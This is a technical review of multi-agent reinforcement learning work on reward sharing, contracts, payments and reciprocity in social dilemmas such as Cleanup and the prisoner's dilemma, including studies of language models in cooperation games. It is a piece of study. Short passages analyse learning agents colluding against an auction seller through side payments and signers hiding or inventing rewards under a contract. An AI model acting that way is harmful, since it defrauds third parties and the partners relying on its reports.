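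Li and colleagues didn't test RESVO with selfish co-players, but their analysis of the prisoner's dilemma suggests what would happen. With their payoffs, an agent that cooperates at rate θ₁ with a partner that cooperates at rate θ₂ earns −2 − θ₁ + 2θ₂ on average. Its sharing function therefore favours more cooperation from the partner and less from the agent itself. Two RESVO agents can still end up cooperating, because each gains twice as much from the other's cooperation as it loses from its own. A selfish partner would give the agent no such encouragement, so the agent would learn to defect, while its gifts might still persuade the partner to cooperate. (Like the paper's analysis, this leaves out the terms that encourage roles.)

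This protection requires the agent to keep learning. In the experiment, RESVO agents almost stopped sharing once they cooperated, but they kept cooperating even though defecting would have earned them more each round. Perhaps they no longer explored enough to discover this. If so, a defector that arrived after training could exploit them.

### Self, team and everyone

In credo tuning, an agent divides its reward between itself, its team and the whole group. These three fractions are its "credo", written ψ, φ and ω, and they add up to 1. An earlier paper, *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), kept them fixed and found that sharing everything wasn't the best choice in Cleanup. Six agents that shared all their reward equally earned an average of 230.3 per episode, typically with four cleaning and two picking apples. When each agent kept 20% and shared the rest with the whole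 group, typically only two cleaned, and the average rose to 305.5. Teams of two that shared only within the team also did well.

Under full sharing, each of the six agents gets 1/6 of every apple, whoever picks it. If each agent keeps 20% and shares the rest, the picker gets 0.2 + 0.8/6, or 1/3, while each of the others gets about 0.13, so an agent gets more from picking an apple than from another agent picking it.

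Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, point to the same learning problem that led OpenAI to start its Dota 2 players with a low team spirit. Suppose each of six agents picks an apple in 10% of steps. A selfish agent gets a reward of 1, only in those steps. If all six share equally, each gets some reward in about 47% of steps, but it is usually only 1/6. Most of each agent's total reward then comes from other agents' actions.

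Radke and Tilbury therefore let each agent adjust its own credo, using a learned policy instead of D3C's random changes to the weights. Agent i's acting policy learns from

R_i^cr = ψ_i·R_i + (φ_i / Σ_{j∈T} φ_j) · Σ_{j∈T} φ_j·R_j + (ω_i / Σ_j ω_j) · Σ_j ω_j·R_j

where R_i is its game reward and T is its team. The agent keeps the first part. The second is its payout from a pool shared by the team, and the third is its payout from a pool shared by everyone. Each agent puts a fraction of its reward into each pool, and the pool pays agents in proportion to the fractions they pledged. All the money in a pool is paid out, so the rule is budget balanced.

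The credo policy uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Each state is one of the 21 credos whose fractions are multiples of 0.2. The policy can leave the credo unchanged or move 0.2 from one fraction to another, which can be done in six ways. It makes a choice every 96 episodes, so that the acting policy has time to adapt to each new credo, and it chooses at random 20% of the time. It learns from the agent's average R^cr over those episodes, so it is trained to increase the agent's own reward, including what the agent gets from the pools.

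In the first experiment, six agents in three teams of two began by sharing everything with the whole group. By the end of training they averaged 320 in Cleanup, compared with 264 for agents that kept sharing everything. Tilbury and Radke (2025), in *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, later reported a larger improvement of 34.2% over the fully shared setting. Agents that always shared only with their team earned slightly more than agents that adjusted how much they shared, but their earnings were distributed less equally.

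Tilbury and Radke then trained new acting policies with the learned shares held fixed. These agents earned the highest average reward, slightly more than those with fixed team sharing, and their rewards were again more equal. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on continually adjusting the shares. The adjustments may have reduced the original agents' rewards, since a fifth of the credo policy's choices were random. But agents with fixed shares can't respond to a free-rider by sharing less, and the experiments included no free-riders.

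In one run from the first experiment, three agents cleaned at first. When one cleaner's teammate stopped putting reward into the team pool, the cleaner responded by switching to picking apples. This helped the group because it had too many cleaners, but the same response would have hurt a group with too few.

### What the common pool rewards

The payout rule excludes agents that pledge nothing, but it still allows free-riding because the payout depends on the fraction an agent pledges, regardless of how much it earns. Suppose one agent earns nothing and pledges 100%, while another earns 10 and pledges 20%. The pool contains 2, and the first agent receives 1/1.2 of it, or about 1.67. The second agent ends up with about 8.33 instead of 10.

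More generally, rearranging the formula shows that agent i's net payment into the group's pool is

ω_i · (R_i − R̄), where R̄ = Σ_j ω_j·R_j / Σ_j ω_j

R̄ is the average reward, weighted by the fraction each agent pledges. Agents that earn more than R̄ put more reward into the pool than they get back, and those that earn less come out ahead. Being cut off is therefore a threat only to agents that would gain from the pool.

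In Cleanup, only the agents that pick few apples gain. Suppose a group has two cleaners, one idle agent and three pickers that each earn 10, and one picker pledges nothing. No reward goes through the teams.

| | Earns | Pledges | Ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cleaner | 0 | 100% | 1.18 |
| Idle agent | 0 | 100% | 1.18 |
| Each of two pickers | 10 | 20% | 8.24 |
| Third picker | 10 | 0% | 10.00 |

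The pool gives reward to the cleaners, which is useful because they get none from the game, but it gives the idle agent just as much. The picker that pledges nothing gets the most reward. If it pledged 20% like the other pickers, it would get 8.33 and each cleaner would get 1.67. Pledging would benefit it only if the cleaners would otherwise clean less, and it might not learn this if the other pickers' pledges kept them cleaning.

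A credo policy that serves its own agent should learn to pledge less when the agent picks apples and more when it cleans. One team in Radke and Tilbury's experiment fits this pattern. Its picker kept slightly more for itself, and its cleaner pledged more to the whole group. The pickers might have pledged even less over a longer run. The agents also started with all their reward pooled, so the experiments don't show whether selfish agents would learn to pool theirs.

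The rule works much better in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. If the agents pledge ω₁ and ω₂, the result is the same as if each gave the other a share of

g = ω₁ω₂ / (ω₁ + ω₂)

If one agent pledges nothing, g is zero, so the other agent gets its whole pledge back and both defect. When both pledge, g is the same in both directions, so neither can gain by giving less than it gets. Cooperation is dominant when g exceeds 1/7 (see the first section), so two agents with equal pledges must each pledge more than 2/7, or at least 0.4 if pledges come in steps of 0.2. If one of them then cut its pledge to zero, both would return to defection once their acting policies had adapted, and both would be worse off. A credo policy that waited long enough would then have an incentive to restore the pledge.

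This resembles Levine's model with λ at 1, where both players put the same weight on each other. The advantage comes from the symmetry of the game. In Cleanup, where some agents collect apples and others clean for no reward, the collectors can still gain by leaving the pool.

### Language models that stopped sharing information

*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in groups of language models. Four copies of a small model each receive a private number, and the group succeeds if any copy submits all four numbers in order. The copies can message one another at any time. The researchers compared a reward for the whole team with individual rewards, without a second policy to adjust how the copies shared reward.

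With a team reward, most groups learned to have each copy broadcast its number once, and the groups succeeded 93% of the time. When each copy earned a reward only for submitting a correct list itself, the success rate was 13%. Sending its number helps only a copy's teammates, so these copies increasingly read incoming messages before sending their own numbers, and many eventually sent nothing.

In another task, however, where the copies searched a maze of rooms for an exit, those with individual rewards succeeded about as often as those with a team reward. Any copy could find the exit alone, and reports from the others helped it do so. Jha and colleagues used small models and only one training run per condition, so the exact success rates may not hold up, but the contrast between the tasks makes sense.

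All the copies in these groups used the same policy, which learned to free-ride by withholding information when it was trained on individual rewards. The copies could send private messages, so they could have given their numbers only to teammates that had sent theirs, but they apparently didn't learn to do this.

A modest share of teammates' rewards might have been enough to change this. Suppose sending a number uses 1% of the tokens a copy may generate, and individual rewards have the same token penalty as the team reward, at most 25%. Sending then lowers a successful copy's reward by 0.0025. If the message raises each of three teammates' chances of success by 50 percentage points, and success is worth about 1, the sender needs only about 0.2% of each teammate's reward to make up for the penalty. But this works only if the other copies are already sending their numbers. If they aren't, one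 more number doesn't let anyone complete the list, so even full sharing of reward gives a copy no reason to send first. As in a Stag Hunt, sharing reward makes cooperation worthwhile but doesn't ensure that it starts. The team-reward groups had an easier start, because in about half of them every copy was already sending its number early in training.

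## Exchanging reward by agreement or trade

In the credo experiments, an agent that pledged nothing to the common pool received nothing from it. Agents can set a similar condition explicitly by signing a contract before they play or by trading shares in each other's reward. A free-rider that refuses to sign or trade gets no transfers from the others, though it may still benefit from their work.

### The least that agents have to share

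*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* studies a contract that all n agents sign once, before the game begins. Each agent keeps a share s of its future reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent i ends up with

r_i′ = s·r_i + [(1 − s) / (n − 1)] · Σ_{j≠i} r_j

The paper considers a dilemma resolved when cooperation becomes dominant. The self-interest level is the largest share s of their own reward that agents can keep while meeting this condition. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, both agents have to give away 1/7 of their reward, so the level is 6/7. In the paper's version, an agent gains 1 by defecting and gives its partner 3 by cooperating. Cooperation is dominant when 3(1 − s) is at least s, so the level is 3/4.

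A low level means a hard dilemma. The level can't fall below 1/n, because at 1/n each of the n agents receives an equal share of the total reward and gains from anything that raises it. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the level, but it can greatly change the price of anarchy.

Sharing equally with everyone can be wasteful. Suppose ten agents sit in a circle, and each one's cooperation gives 3 to the next agent only. If they all share equally, an agent gets back only a ninth of what its neighbour gives away, and the self-interest level is 1/4. But if each agent gives a quarter of its reward to the one co-player whose cooperation benefits it, it can keep 3/4, however large the circle. The paper also defines a general self-interest level, which allows any pattern of transfers and measures how much the agent that keeps the least can retain. In a three-player circle, targeted transfers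 raise the level from 3/5 to 3/4. They make no difference when each agent's cooperation benefits all the others equally, since everyone then needs a share of everyone else's reward.

D3C agents can reach a similar pattern without a contract, because they tend to give the largest shares of their losses to the co-players that most affect those losses.

The contract specifies only transfers of reward, not how agents must behave. This is convenient in a game like Cleanup, where it would be tedious to define cooperation for every situation. A selfish agent has a reason to sign because the recipients of its reward then have a reason to help it earn more.

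### Measuring the level in grid-world games

Grid-world games have no payoff table from which to calculate the self-interest level, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training agents. They first trained selfish agents, adding players one at a time so that the agents could learn the game before it became crowded. Then they lowered s in steps while the same agents kept learning. They chose this difficult start because, if agents abandon even a settled selfish pattern, learning probably leads to cooperation from other starts too. Their estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward isn't statistically worse than the best total they measured.

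In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as a patch empties and never regrow once the last apple is gone. The average total jumped from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29, so the level lies between the two. In a seven-player version of Cleanup, the total rose more gradually, from 3,646 at s = 0.33 to 4,173 at 0.29 and 4,613 at 0.25. Willis and colleagues put the level there between 0.25 and 0.29, rejecting 0.29 on a p-value of 0.06 with a cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, Cleanup would have had the same range as Commons Harvest. They also ran only five seeds per setting, so the two games may well be equally hard.

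At s = 0.25, each of the seven agents gives 12.5% of its reward to each of the others. This is close to the best setting in the credo experiments, where six agents in effect kept a third of their reward and gave about 13% to each co-player. Willis and colleagues found that agents did better at the self-interest level than with an equal split. They suggest that keeping more reward makes learning easier. OpenAI started its Dota 2 players with a low team spirit for the same reason.

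Before the exchange, three agents in one Cleanup run cleaned the river at the start of each episode and left as soon as apples appeared. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full-time. If the other six picked equal numbers of apples, the cleaner would get 12.5% of the group's reward at s = 0.25, and each picker would get 14.6%. This split is far more even than in the LASE groups, where the cleaner seems to have received about a sixth of what each collector kept.

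A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Selfish agents that trained from scratch ate almost only red mushrooms, which reward just the eater, even though green ones reward everybody. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat them too. Agents that had trained with gradually more players learned this without sharing any reward, and sharing didn't improve their results. So when selfish agents do badly, it may be because they failed to learn what was good for them.

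Every agent in these groups signed the contract. Willis and colleagues afterwards mixed cooperative and selfish policies, with learning stopped and no reward transferred between agents. In Commons Harvest, a selfish policy always earned more than a cooperative one, no matter how many of the others cooperated. An agent that learned to cooperate under a contract is therefore easy to exploit if it stops learning and then meets agents outside the contract.

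### When some agents refuse to sign

A public goods game can illustrate a contract that covers only part of a group. Each of n agents has 1 unit, which it can keep or contribute. The game multiplies every contribution by r and splits the result equally among all n agents. Suppose k agents have signed the contract, and each keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest among the other signers. The example assumes that the game lasts a single round, that transfers count as income, and that agents want only to raise their own income.

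When a signer contributes, its own reward changes by r/n − 1, and the reward of each of the other k − 1 signers rises by r/n. After the exchange, the contributor's income has changed by

s·(r/n − 1) + [(1 − s) / (k − 1)] · (k − 1) · r/n = r/n − s

A signer therefore gains by contributing when s is below r/n and is indifferent when s equals r/n. With ten agents and r = 2, signers can keep up to 20% of their reward. An outsider would lose 0.8 by contributing, so it keeps its money.

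| Signers | Income of each signer | Income of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – |

The condition s ≤ r/n doesn't depend on the number of signers, so signers keep cooperating however many agents stay out. Once more than five have signed, they are better off than if every agent defected. But each outsider earns 1 more than a signer, because it receives its share of every contribution and makes none. A signer that leaves gains 0.8, the same amount that an agent without a contract gains by not contributing. The contract therefore gets signers to contribute, but agents have the same incentive not to sign as they had not to contribute.

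Agents can also cooperate partially. Willis and colleagues describe a public goods game in which the first part of each contribution earns a higher return than the rest. If the first half is multiplied by 3 and the second half by 2, ten signers contribute half when they keep between 20% and 30% of their reward, and everything when they keep less than 20%.

One remedy for the joining problem is a quota. Suppose the contract takes effect only if at least six of the ten agents sign, and exactly six do. If one of the six left, the contract would lapse and that agent's income would fall from 1.2 to 1, so all six stay. The four outsiders still get 2.2 each, so every signer would rather be an outsider. With a quota of ten, no agent can benefit from the contract without signing it. If the other nine sign, an agent gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing, and signing never makes it worse off.

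The drawback of requiring every agent to sign is that the contract fails if one refuses, even if it refuses only because its programmer never thought of contracts. A quota of nine out of ten tolerates one such agent, but it also gives the other nine a reason to hope that someone else will fill the quota. The quota matters less when cooperation is excludable, as in D3C's ten-player prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that stays out of the contract also misses out on the cooperation.

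### Trading shares in each other's reward

Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, let agents learn how much reward to exchange. In their prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. The agents learned to defect in a version where they chose at every step whether to cooperate and whether to share, and where the game split their rewards equally if both chose to share.

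This version lets an agent opt out of sharing at the same moment it defects, which is a problem because it then earns 0 instead of −1 against a partner that cooperates and offers to share. If the two had to decide whether to share before choosing whether to cooperate, both would gain by agreeing to share, since cooperating is the better choice once they split their rewards.

In another version, the agents swapped shares and kept them in later rounds. A swap went through only if both agents agreed. These agents did learn to cooperate, but only after drifting into a long period of mutual defection. A likely reason is that an agent also needs its partner's consent to buy back its own shares, which makes a swap something like a binding contract.

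Cooperating becomes the better move in this game once each agent holds a third of its partner's reward. Agents that traded in steps of 10% ended up with about 60% of their partner's reward, more than they needed. The first three swaps don't change which move is better, so a learner that judges each swap separately would have little reason to start.

All of these swaps were one for one, which is fair in a symmetric game. In Cleanup, however, an agent that only cleans gets no reward of its own, so a share in its reward is worth nothing. Kölle and colleagues tried a two-agent version in which each agent named the fraction of its reward that it wanted to keep, and the higher figure applied to both. The agents divided the work and reached a total reward of around 11, but it wasn't clear whether this would last.

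Suppose the picker earns 10 if the river is clean and nothing otherwise, and the cleaner has no other way to earn anything. A swap of 10% gives the cleaner 1, and a swap of 90% gives it 9. Both agents do better under either swap than with no deal, so mutual benefit alone can't determine the price. Kölle and colleagues think the hardest part of making such a market work is setting fair prices and finding a series of trades that leads to a good distribution of shares. They suggest a broker that sets prices and matches buyers with sellers.

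They also see no clear way for agents to exploit one another through the market, which seems too optimistic. As with the credo pool, an idle agent could profit as much as a cleaner, here by swapping half of its own reward, which is zero, for half of a picker's.

Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Market Games*, tested a similar market with up to 16 agents. A share gives its holder a fixed dividend from another agent's reward, and the seller can charge for it or give it away. The researchers expect an agent with a lot at stake to give shares away, since it wants others to take an interest in its success. In their Refinery game, one type of agent can consume a raw good for a reward of 0.02, or refine it so that another type can consume it for a reward of 5. Groups did better with a market than without one. But a dividend of 0.4% (0.02 / 5) is enough to make refining worthwhile,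 so the game is an easy test of the market.

In a second game, agents with urgent and less urgent tasks competed for machines. Higher prices gave the agents with less urgent tasks a larger part of the total reward. In the share market, higher prices also reduced that total.

### Payments that one agent starts alone

An agent can start paying others without anyone else's agreement. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) analyses games in which people use learning agents to play on their behalf and can let those agents pay each other. Each user first sets a rule for how much their agent pays every other player after each possible outcome. The agents then play many rounds using no-regret learning, which means that in the long run they do at least as well as they would have done with any single fixed action.

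In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, user A could have its agent give B's agent slightly more than 0.2 in reward whenever A's agent defects and B's cooperates. B's agent then learns to cooperate. A's agent defects and ends up with almost 1, while B's gets barely more than the 0 each would get from mutual defection. Together they earn half of what mutual cooperation would bring. The outcome is much the same when a LASE agent plays a selfish learner.

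Kolumbus and colleagues show that such one-sided outcomes can be stable in prisoner's dilemmas, but A's agent must also promise B's agent a very large payment whenever A's agent cooperates. This makes cooperating so expensive for A's agent that B's user can't profitably pay it to do so.

In a wide range of games, at least one user provably gains by starting to pay, so having no payments isn't stable. In two-player games, every equilibrium with payments is at least as good for both users as having no payments, because a user who was worse off could have its agent hand back the other's payments.

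Trading reward for contributions is less promising in a large group. In the ten-player public goods game, an agent would have to give a contributor 0.8 for a contribution that returns only 0.2 to the giver. The nine agents other than the contributor gain 1.8 in total, so together they could give the 0.8 and still come out ahead. But as in the joining problem, each would rather leave the giving to the others.

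Agents can also use payments to cooperate at somebody else's expense, as when bidders in an auction collude against the seller. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The user with the highest valuation can have its agent pay the other agents a tiny amount to bid zero, and the seller then gets almost nothing. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If two bidders value the item at 1 and 0.5, the first does best by paying the second 0.25 whenever the second bids zero. The first bidder's average gain rises from 0.5 to 0.5625 and the second's from 0 to 0.25, while the seller's revenue falls by more than half.

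### Language models that write their own contracts

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts with other ways to support cooperation among language models. They tested five models from 2024 and 2025, one of them with and without step-by-step reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points. The models played four social dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player can invest with another, and a game in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other.

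For the contracts, each player proposed payments that would depend on what the players did. The players voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to accept the winning proposal. Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a third party whose rules they knew in advance, such as cooperating only if everyone had done the same. The other two mechanisms were repeated play with the same partner, and reputation, where partners changed every round but players could see each other's records.

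In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column gives the result after simulated selection, in which the models that earned the most became more common.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, with partners' own records | 0.32 | not measured |
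| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, nearly all the models defected in every game. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated, and selection eliminated it. With contracts or mediation, selection instead made cooperation almost universal.

In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing a best choice whatever the others did, and in the prisoner's dilemma 81% would have done the same for cooperating. But the gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14 on average, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice when it had a contract with models that occasionally defected. Selection mostly fixed this by making those models rarer.

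The joining problem hardly arises in these games because the groups are so small. In the three-player public goods game, two contributors earn 1 each, the same as if nobody contributed. They have no reason to go ahead without the third player, who therefore can't count on a free ride. In a group of ten, however, six can profitably go ahead without the rest.

The reputation results are relevant to whether cooperators can drop free-riders and still cooperate with each other. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. However, they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, and they missed most of the possible gains.

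In theory, how reliably contracts lead to cooperation depends on the rules for proposing them. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, proved that with a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is best for the group. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game. The proof requires that all players see the full state of the game. Tewolde and colleagues point out that designs with this guarantee can divide the gains very unequally. Their own design lacks the guarantee, so players may still reach an equilibrium in which they reject every contract and then defect.

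### Enforcement and hidden rewards

A contract to exchange reward needs a currency that all the agents value equally and a way to enforce the transfers. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* leaves the method of enforcement open. Companies could rely on courts, and software agents on smart contracts, which are programs that transfer the currency automatically when certain conditions hold. Agents could also submit programs that inspect each other before playing the game on their behalf. A promise may be enough if reputations matter sufficiently.

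This problem doesn't arise in simulations, because the environment computes and carries out the transfers. But agents may still be unable to pay. In the markets of Schmid and colleagues, an agent normally pays what it owes only when it has earned a positive reward, and some debts remain unpaid when an episode ends.

Enforcing the transfers doesn't guarantee that a signer will cooperate. If the ten agents in the public goods game all sign and keep exactly 20% of their reward, a signer that stops contributing loses nothing, while each of the others loses 0.11. The smallest transfer that resolves a dilemma therefore removes the gain from defecting but doesn't penalize it. If the agents kept 10% instead, the defector would lose 0.1. That would deter an agent that tries to maximize its income, but not one whose designer has made it ignore what it receives.

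False reports are a more serious threat when rewards are private. A signer that hides one unit of reward keeps the fraction 1 − s that it would have passed on, and still receives the same amount from the others. In the public goods game with s = 0.2, it keeps an extra 80% of whatever it hides. Hard dilemmas have low self-interest levels, so signers gain the most from hiding rewards where groups most need a contract.

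A group that expects its members to hide some of their reward can agree that each will keep a smaller share. If the ten agents each agree to keep 10%, contributing is still worthwhile when everyone hides up to a ninth of its reward, but each agent then avoids giving away 90% of whatever it hides. When the contract also shares losses, an agent could invent losses and have the others cover most of them.

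In the experiments on exchanging and trading reward, agents couldn't lie about what they had earned. The closest research that Kolumbus and colleagues cite is on whether users gain by giving their own agents false goals. Users don't gain in first-price auctions with standard learning algorithms and no payments. We can infer little from this about lying to the other signers of an agreement, whom the lie would harm.

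When transfers of reward depend on actions, agents don't need to report their rewards, because the giver only has to see what the other agent did. This is easy in a prisoner's dilemma with two possible moves, but harder in Cleanup, where a free-rider could pretend to clean, as it could with LASE.

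## Payments that depend on what the partner does

An agent with a standing share gives a co-player part of its reward no matter what the co-player does next. In other designs, an agent rewards or penalizes a co-player for particular actions, so a free-rider can lose its payment as soon as it stops contributing. But the agent then has to judge those actions correctly, because a mistake could lead two willing cooperators to stop cooperating with each other.

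### Learning what to pay for

LIO, one of the baselines in the tests of LASE, comes from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020). An LIO agent has an ordinary policy for playing the game and a separate incentive function. This function takes in the agent's observation and the others' actions, and gives each of the others a reward between 0 and a maximum that the designer sets. Training repeats four steps:

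1. The agents play an episode. Agent j's reward is what it earns in the game plus the incentives it receives.
2. Agent j updates its policy parameters from θ_j to θ̂_j = θ_j + β·∇(its expected reward), where β is a learning rate.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Agent i changes the parameters η_i of its incentive function to raise J_i, its own game reward in the second episode, minus α times the incentives it gave in the first.

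Incentives affect J_i only through what the others learn, so the chain rule gives

∂J_i/∂η_i = Σ_{j≠i} (∂θ̂_j/∂η_i)ᵀ · ∂J_i/∂θ̂_j

The first factor is the effect of the incentives on j's update:

∂θ̂_j/∂η_i = β · Σ_t ∇log π_j(a_t | o_t) · (∂G_t/∂η_i)ᵀ

G_t is the discounted reward, including incentives, that j collects from step t onward, and ∇log π_j is the direction that makes j's action more likely. The second factor is the effect of j's new behaviour on i's game reward. Agent i estimates this effect from the second episode.

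In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, suppose B cooperates with probability θ and A pays it η each time. Cooperating lowers B's reward by 0.2, so B's update is θ̂ = θ + β(η − 0.2). Each unit added to η raises θ̂ by β, and each unit of θ̂ is worth 1.2 to A, so A gains 1.2β and loses αθ per unit of added payment. A therefore raises the payment while 1.2β is greater than αθ. Once B always cooperates, θ̂ can't rise any further and A only loses by paying more, so A cuts the payment until it is close to 0.2, where B would start to defect again.

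A partner that never cooperates receives no payment from A if A has learned not to reward defection. An untrained incentive function probably outputs a payment near the middle of its range for every action, so defectors can profit early in training.

Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents with exact gradients learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. They used the same version of the game as Kölle and colleagues, in which each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Pairs of LIO agents that estimated their gradients from play also came close to the best total reward of −2. But when an LIO agent met a selfish learner, the learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected, for a total near −3. In theory, LASE has the same one-sided result.

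In Escape Room, LIO agents approached the highest possible total reward, which is 9 for two players and 8 for three. Agents that could give reward as one of their ordinary actions solved the game only in some runs. A gift usually takes several episodes to change the recipient's behaviour, so within one episode its only effect on an ordinary learner is the loss of the reward it gave away.

Two LIO agents also came close to the best total in Cleanup, with one cleaning while the other collected apples and paid it. LIO agents did very badly, however, in Kong and colleagues' eight-player version. Yang and colleagues tested whether the collector could tell real cleaning from fake, using two scripted agents, one that removed waste and one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. At several points up to episode 35,000, the collector paid the real cleaner significantly more. After episode 40,000 it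 paid for misses too, probably because the partner it trained with no longer missed and it had forgotten the difference. A free-rider arriving then could have earned reward by pretending to clean.

Mistaken payments can also interrupt cooperation. Around episode 30,000, an agent that had been cleaning reliably stopped for a while before the pair recovered. Yang and colleagues attribute the interruption to incentives for the wrong actions while the agents were exploring.

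LIO needs a lot of information about other agents. In the basic version, each agent knows the others' policy parameters and how they update them. A decentralised version estimates their policies from their actions, but it still needs their observations and game rewards, and it solved Escape Room more slowly. LIO also isn't budget balanced, because the cost α affects only how the incentive function learns.

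*Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations* (Hostallero, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents PED-DQN, in which each agent instead signals to the agents it observes how much it values what has just happened. The recipients gradually build these signals into their own rewards, so an agent that benefits its peers learns to keep doing so. Hostallero and colleagues designed the method for agents with separate goals but "some willingness to cooperate", and a free-rider that ignored the signals would have no reason to change.

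### Keeping accounts

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces agents called Reciprocators, which return help and harm through their ordinary moves in the game and need neither gifts nor messages. This can influence any selfish learner, including one that wasn't designed to count gifts as reward.

A Reciprocator measures a co-player's influence much as LASE does, by how much better or worse the co-player's action was for it than expected. Let V_in be the co-player's influence on the Reciprocator and V_out the Reciprocator's influence on the co-player. The Reciprocator keeps a running balance

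B(t) = B(t−1) + V_in(t) − V_out(t)

and adds to its own reward a fixed multiple of

B(t−1) · V_out(t)

The balance B acts as a caring weight. It is positive when the co-player has given more help than it has received, and the Reciprocator then gains by helping it. If the co-player has done net harm, B is negative and the Reciprocator gains by hurting it, much as players in Levine's model do when they meet a spiteful partner. To track the balance, each agent must see the full state of the game and everyone's actions and rewards.

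Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against selfish learners and against agents designed to influence how others learn. One of these, MFOS, is trained over many runs, with opponents that start afresh each time. The table gives average rewards against a selfish learner.

| Agent | Its own reward | The selfish learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Another selfish learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
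| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| MFOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |

The Reciprocator got the learner to cooperate and shared the gains almost equally, whereas MFOS took nearly all of the gains. When the two played each other, the Reciprocator scored −1.06 and MFOS scored −0.98, so the Reciprocator was hardly exploited. In Coins, two Reciprocators earned about 8 per 32 steps, compared with about 2 for a version of LOLA that has to estimate its partner's policy.

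Reciprocators should recover well from a mistaken move. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, suppose that only immediate payoffs count and that both players expect each other to cooperate at the same fixed rate. A Reciprocator's balance then falls by 1.2 in each round where only its partner defects and rises by 1.2 in each round where only it defects. If A defects by accident, B's balance drops to −1.2 and A's rises to 1.2. If each agent defects only when its balance is negative, B then defects once while A cooperates, both balances return to zero, and cooperation resumes. After the same accident, two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting indefinitely.

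A mistaken judgment is more dangerous. If A cooperates but B records a defection, B's balance is −1.2 and A's is still zero. B defects to settle the account, which puts A's balance at −1.2. A then defects, and the two keep alternating, so each averages a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this kind of error. Their agents see the same events, but each learns its own estimates of influence, so their balances could still differ.

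Even without errors, cooperation wasn't stable in the version where agents learned from sampled rounds. A selfish learner that cooperated reliably became predictable, so its influence fell to zero and it earned no further credit. The Reciprocator was then driven mainly by its ordinary reward and began to exploit the learner. The learner defected more often, the Reciprocator returned to cooperation, and the cycle repeated. LASE has a similar weakness because its gifts to a reliable partner shrink.

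Zhou and colleagues didn't include a partner that always defects. By their formula, such a partner would run up a debt at first, giving the Reciprocator a reason to defect in return. Once the Reciprocator fully expected the defections, they would add nothing to the debt, but its ordinary reward would still favour defecting. The Reciprocator updates its expectations only periodically, from stored episodes, to make it harder for a co-player to lower them quickly and then get credit for small favours.

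### Thanks, refusals and the size of a token

In mutual acknowledgment token exchange, or MATE, agents send each other tokens that count as reward. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe an exchange with two steps after every move:

1. Request: an agent checks whether its situation is at least as good as it expected. If so, it thanks its neighbours by sending each a token worth x.
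2. Response: each neighbour checks whether its own situation, including the token, is at least as good as it expected. It replies with +x if so and −x if not.

Each agent checks whether r + γV(next) − V(now) is at least zero, where r is its latest reward and V is its estimate of its future reward. It then learns from the sum of its game reward, the largest token it was sent and the lowest reply it received. Because the sum uses the lowest reply, a harmed neighbour's reply still counts when the other neighbours are satisfied.

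*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) works out how the tokens change a prisoner's dilemma. With the first section's payoffs, two cooperators thank each other and accept, so each learns from a reward of 1 + 2x. A defector thanks its victim and the victim refuses, so the defector gets 1.2 − x and the victim gets −0.2 + x. Two defectors exchange nothing and get 0. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the partner does if x is above 0.2.

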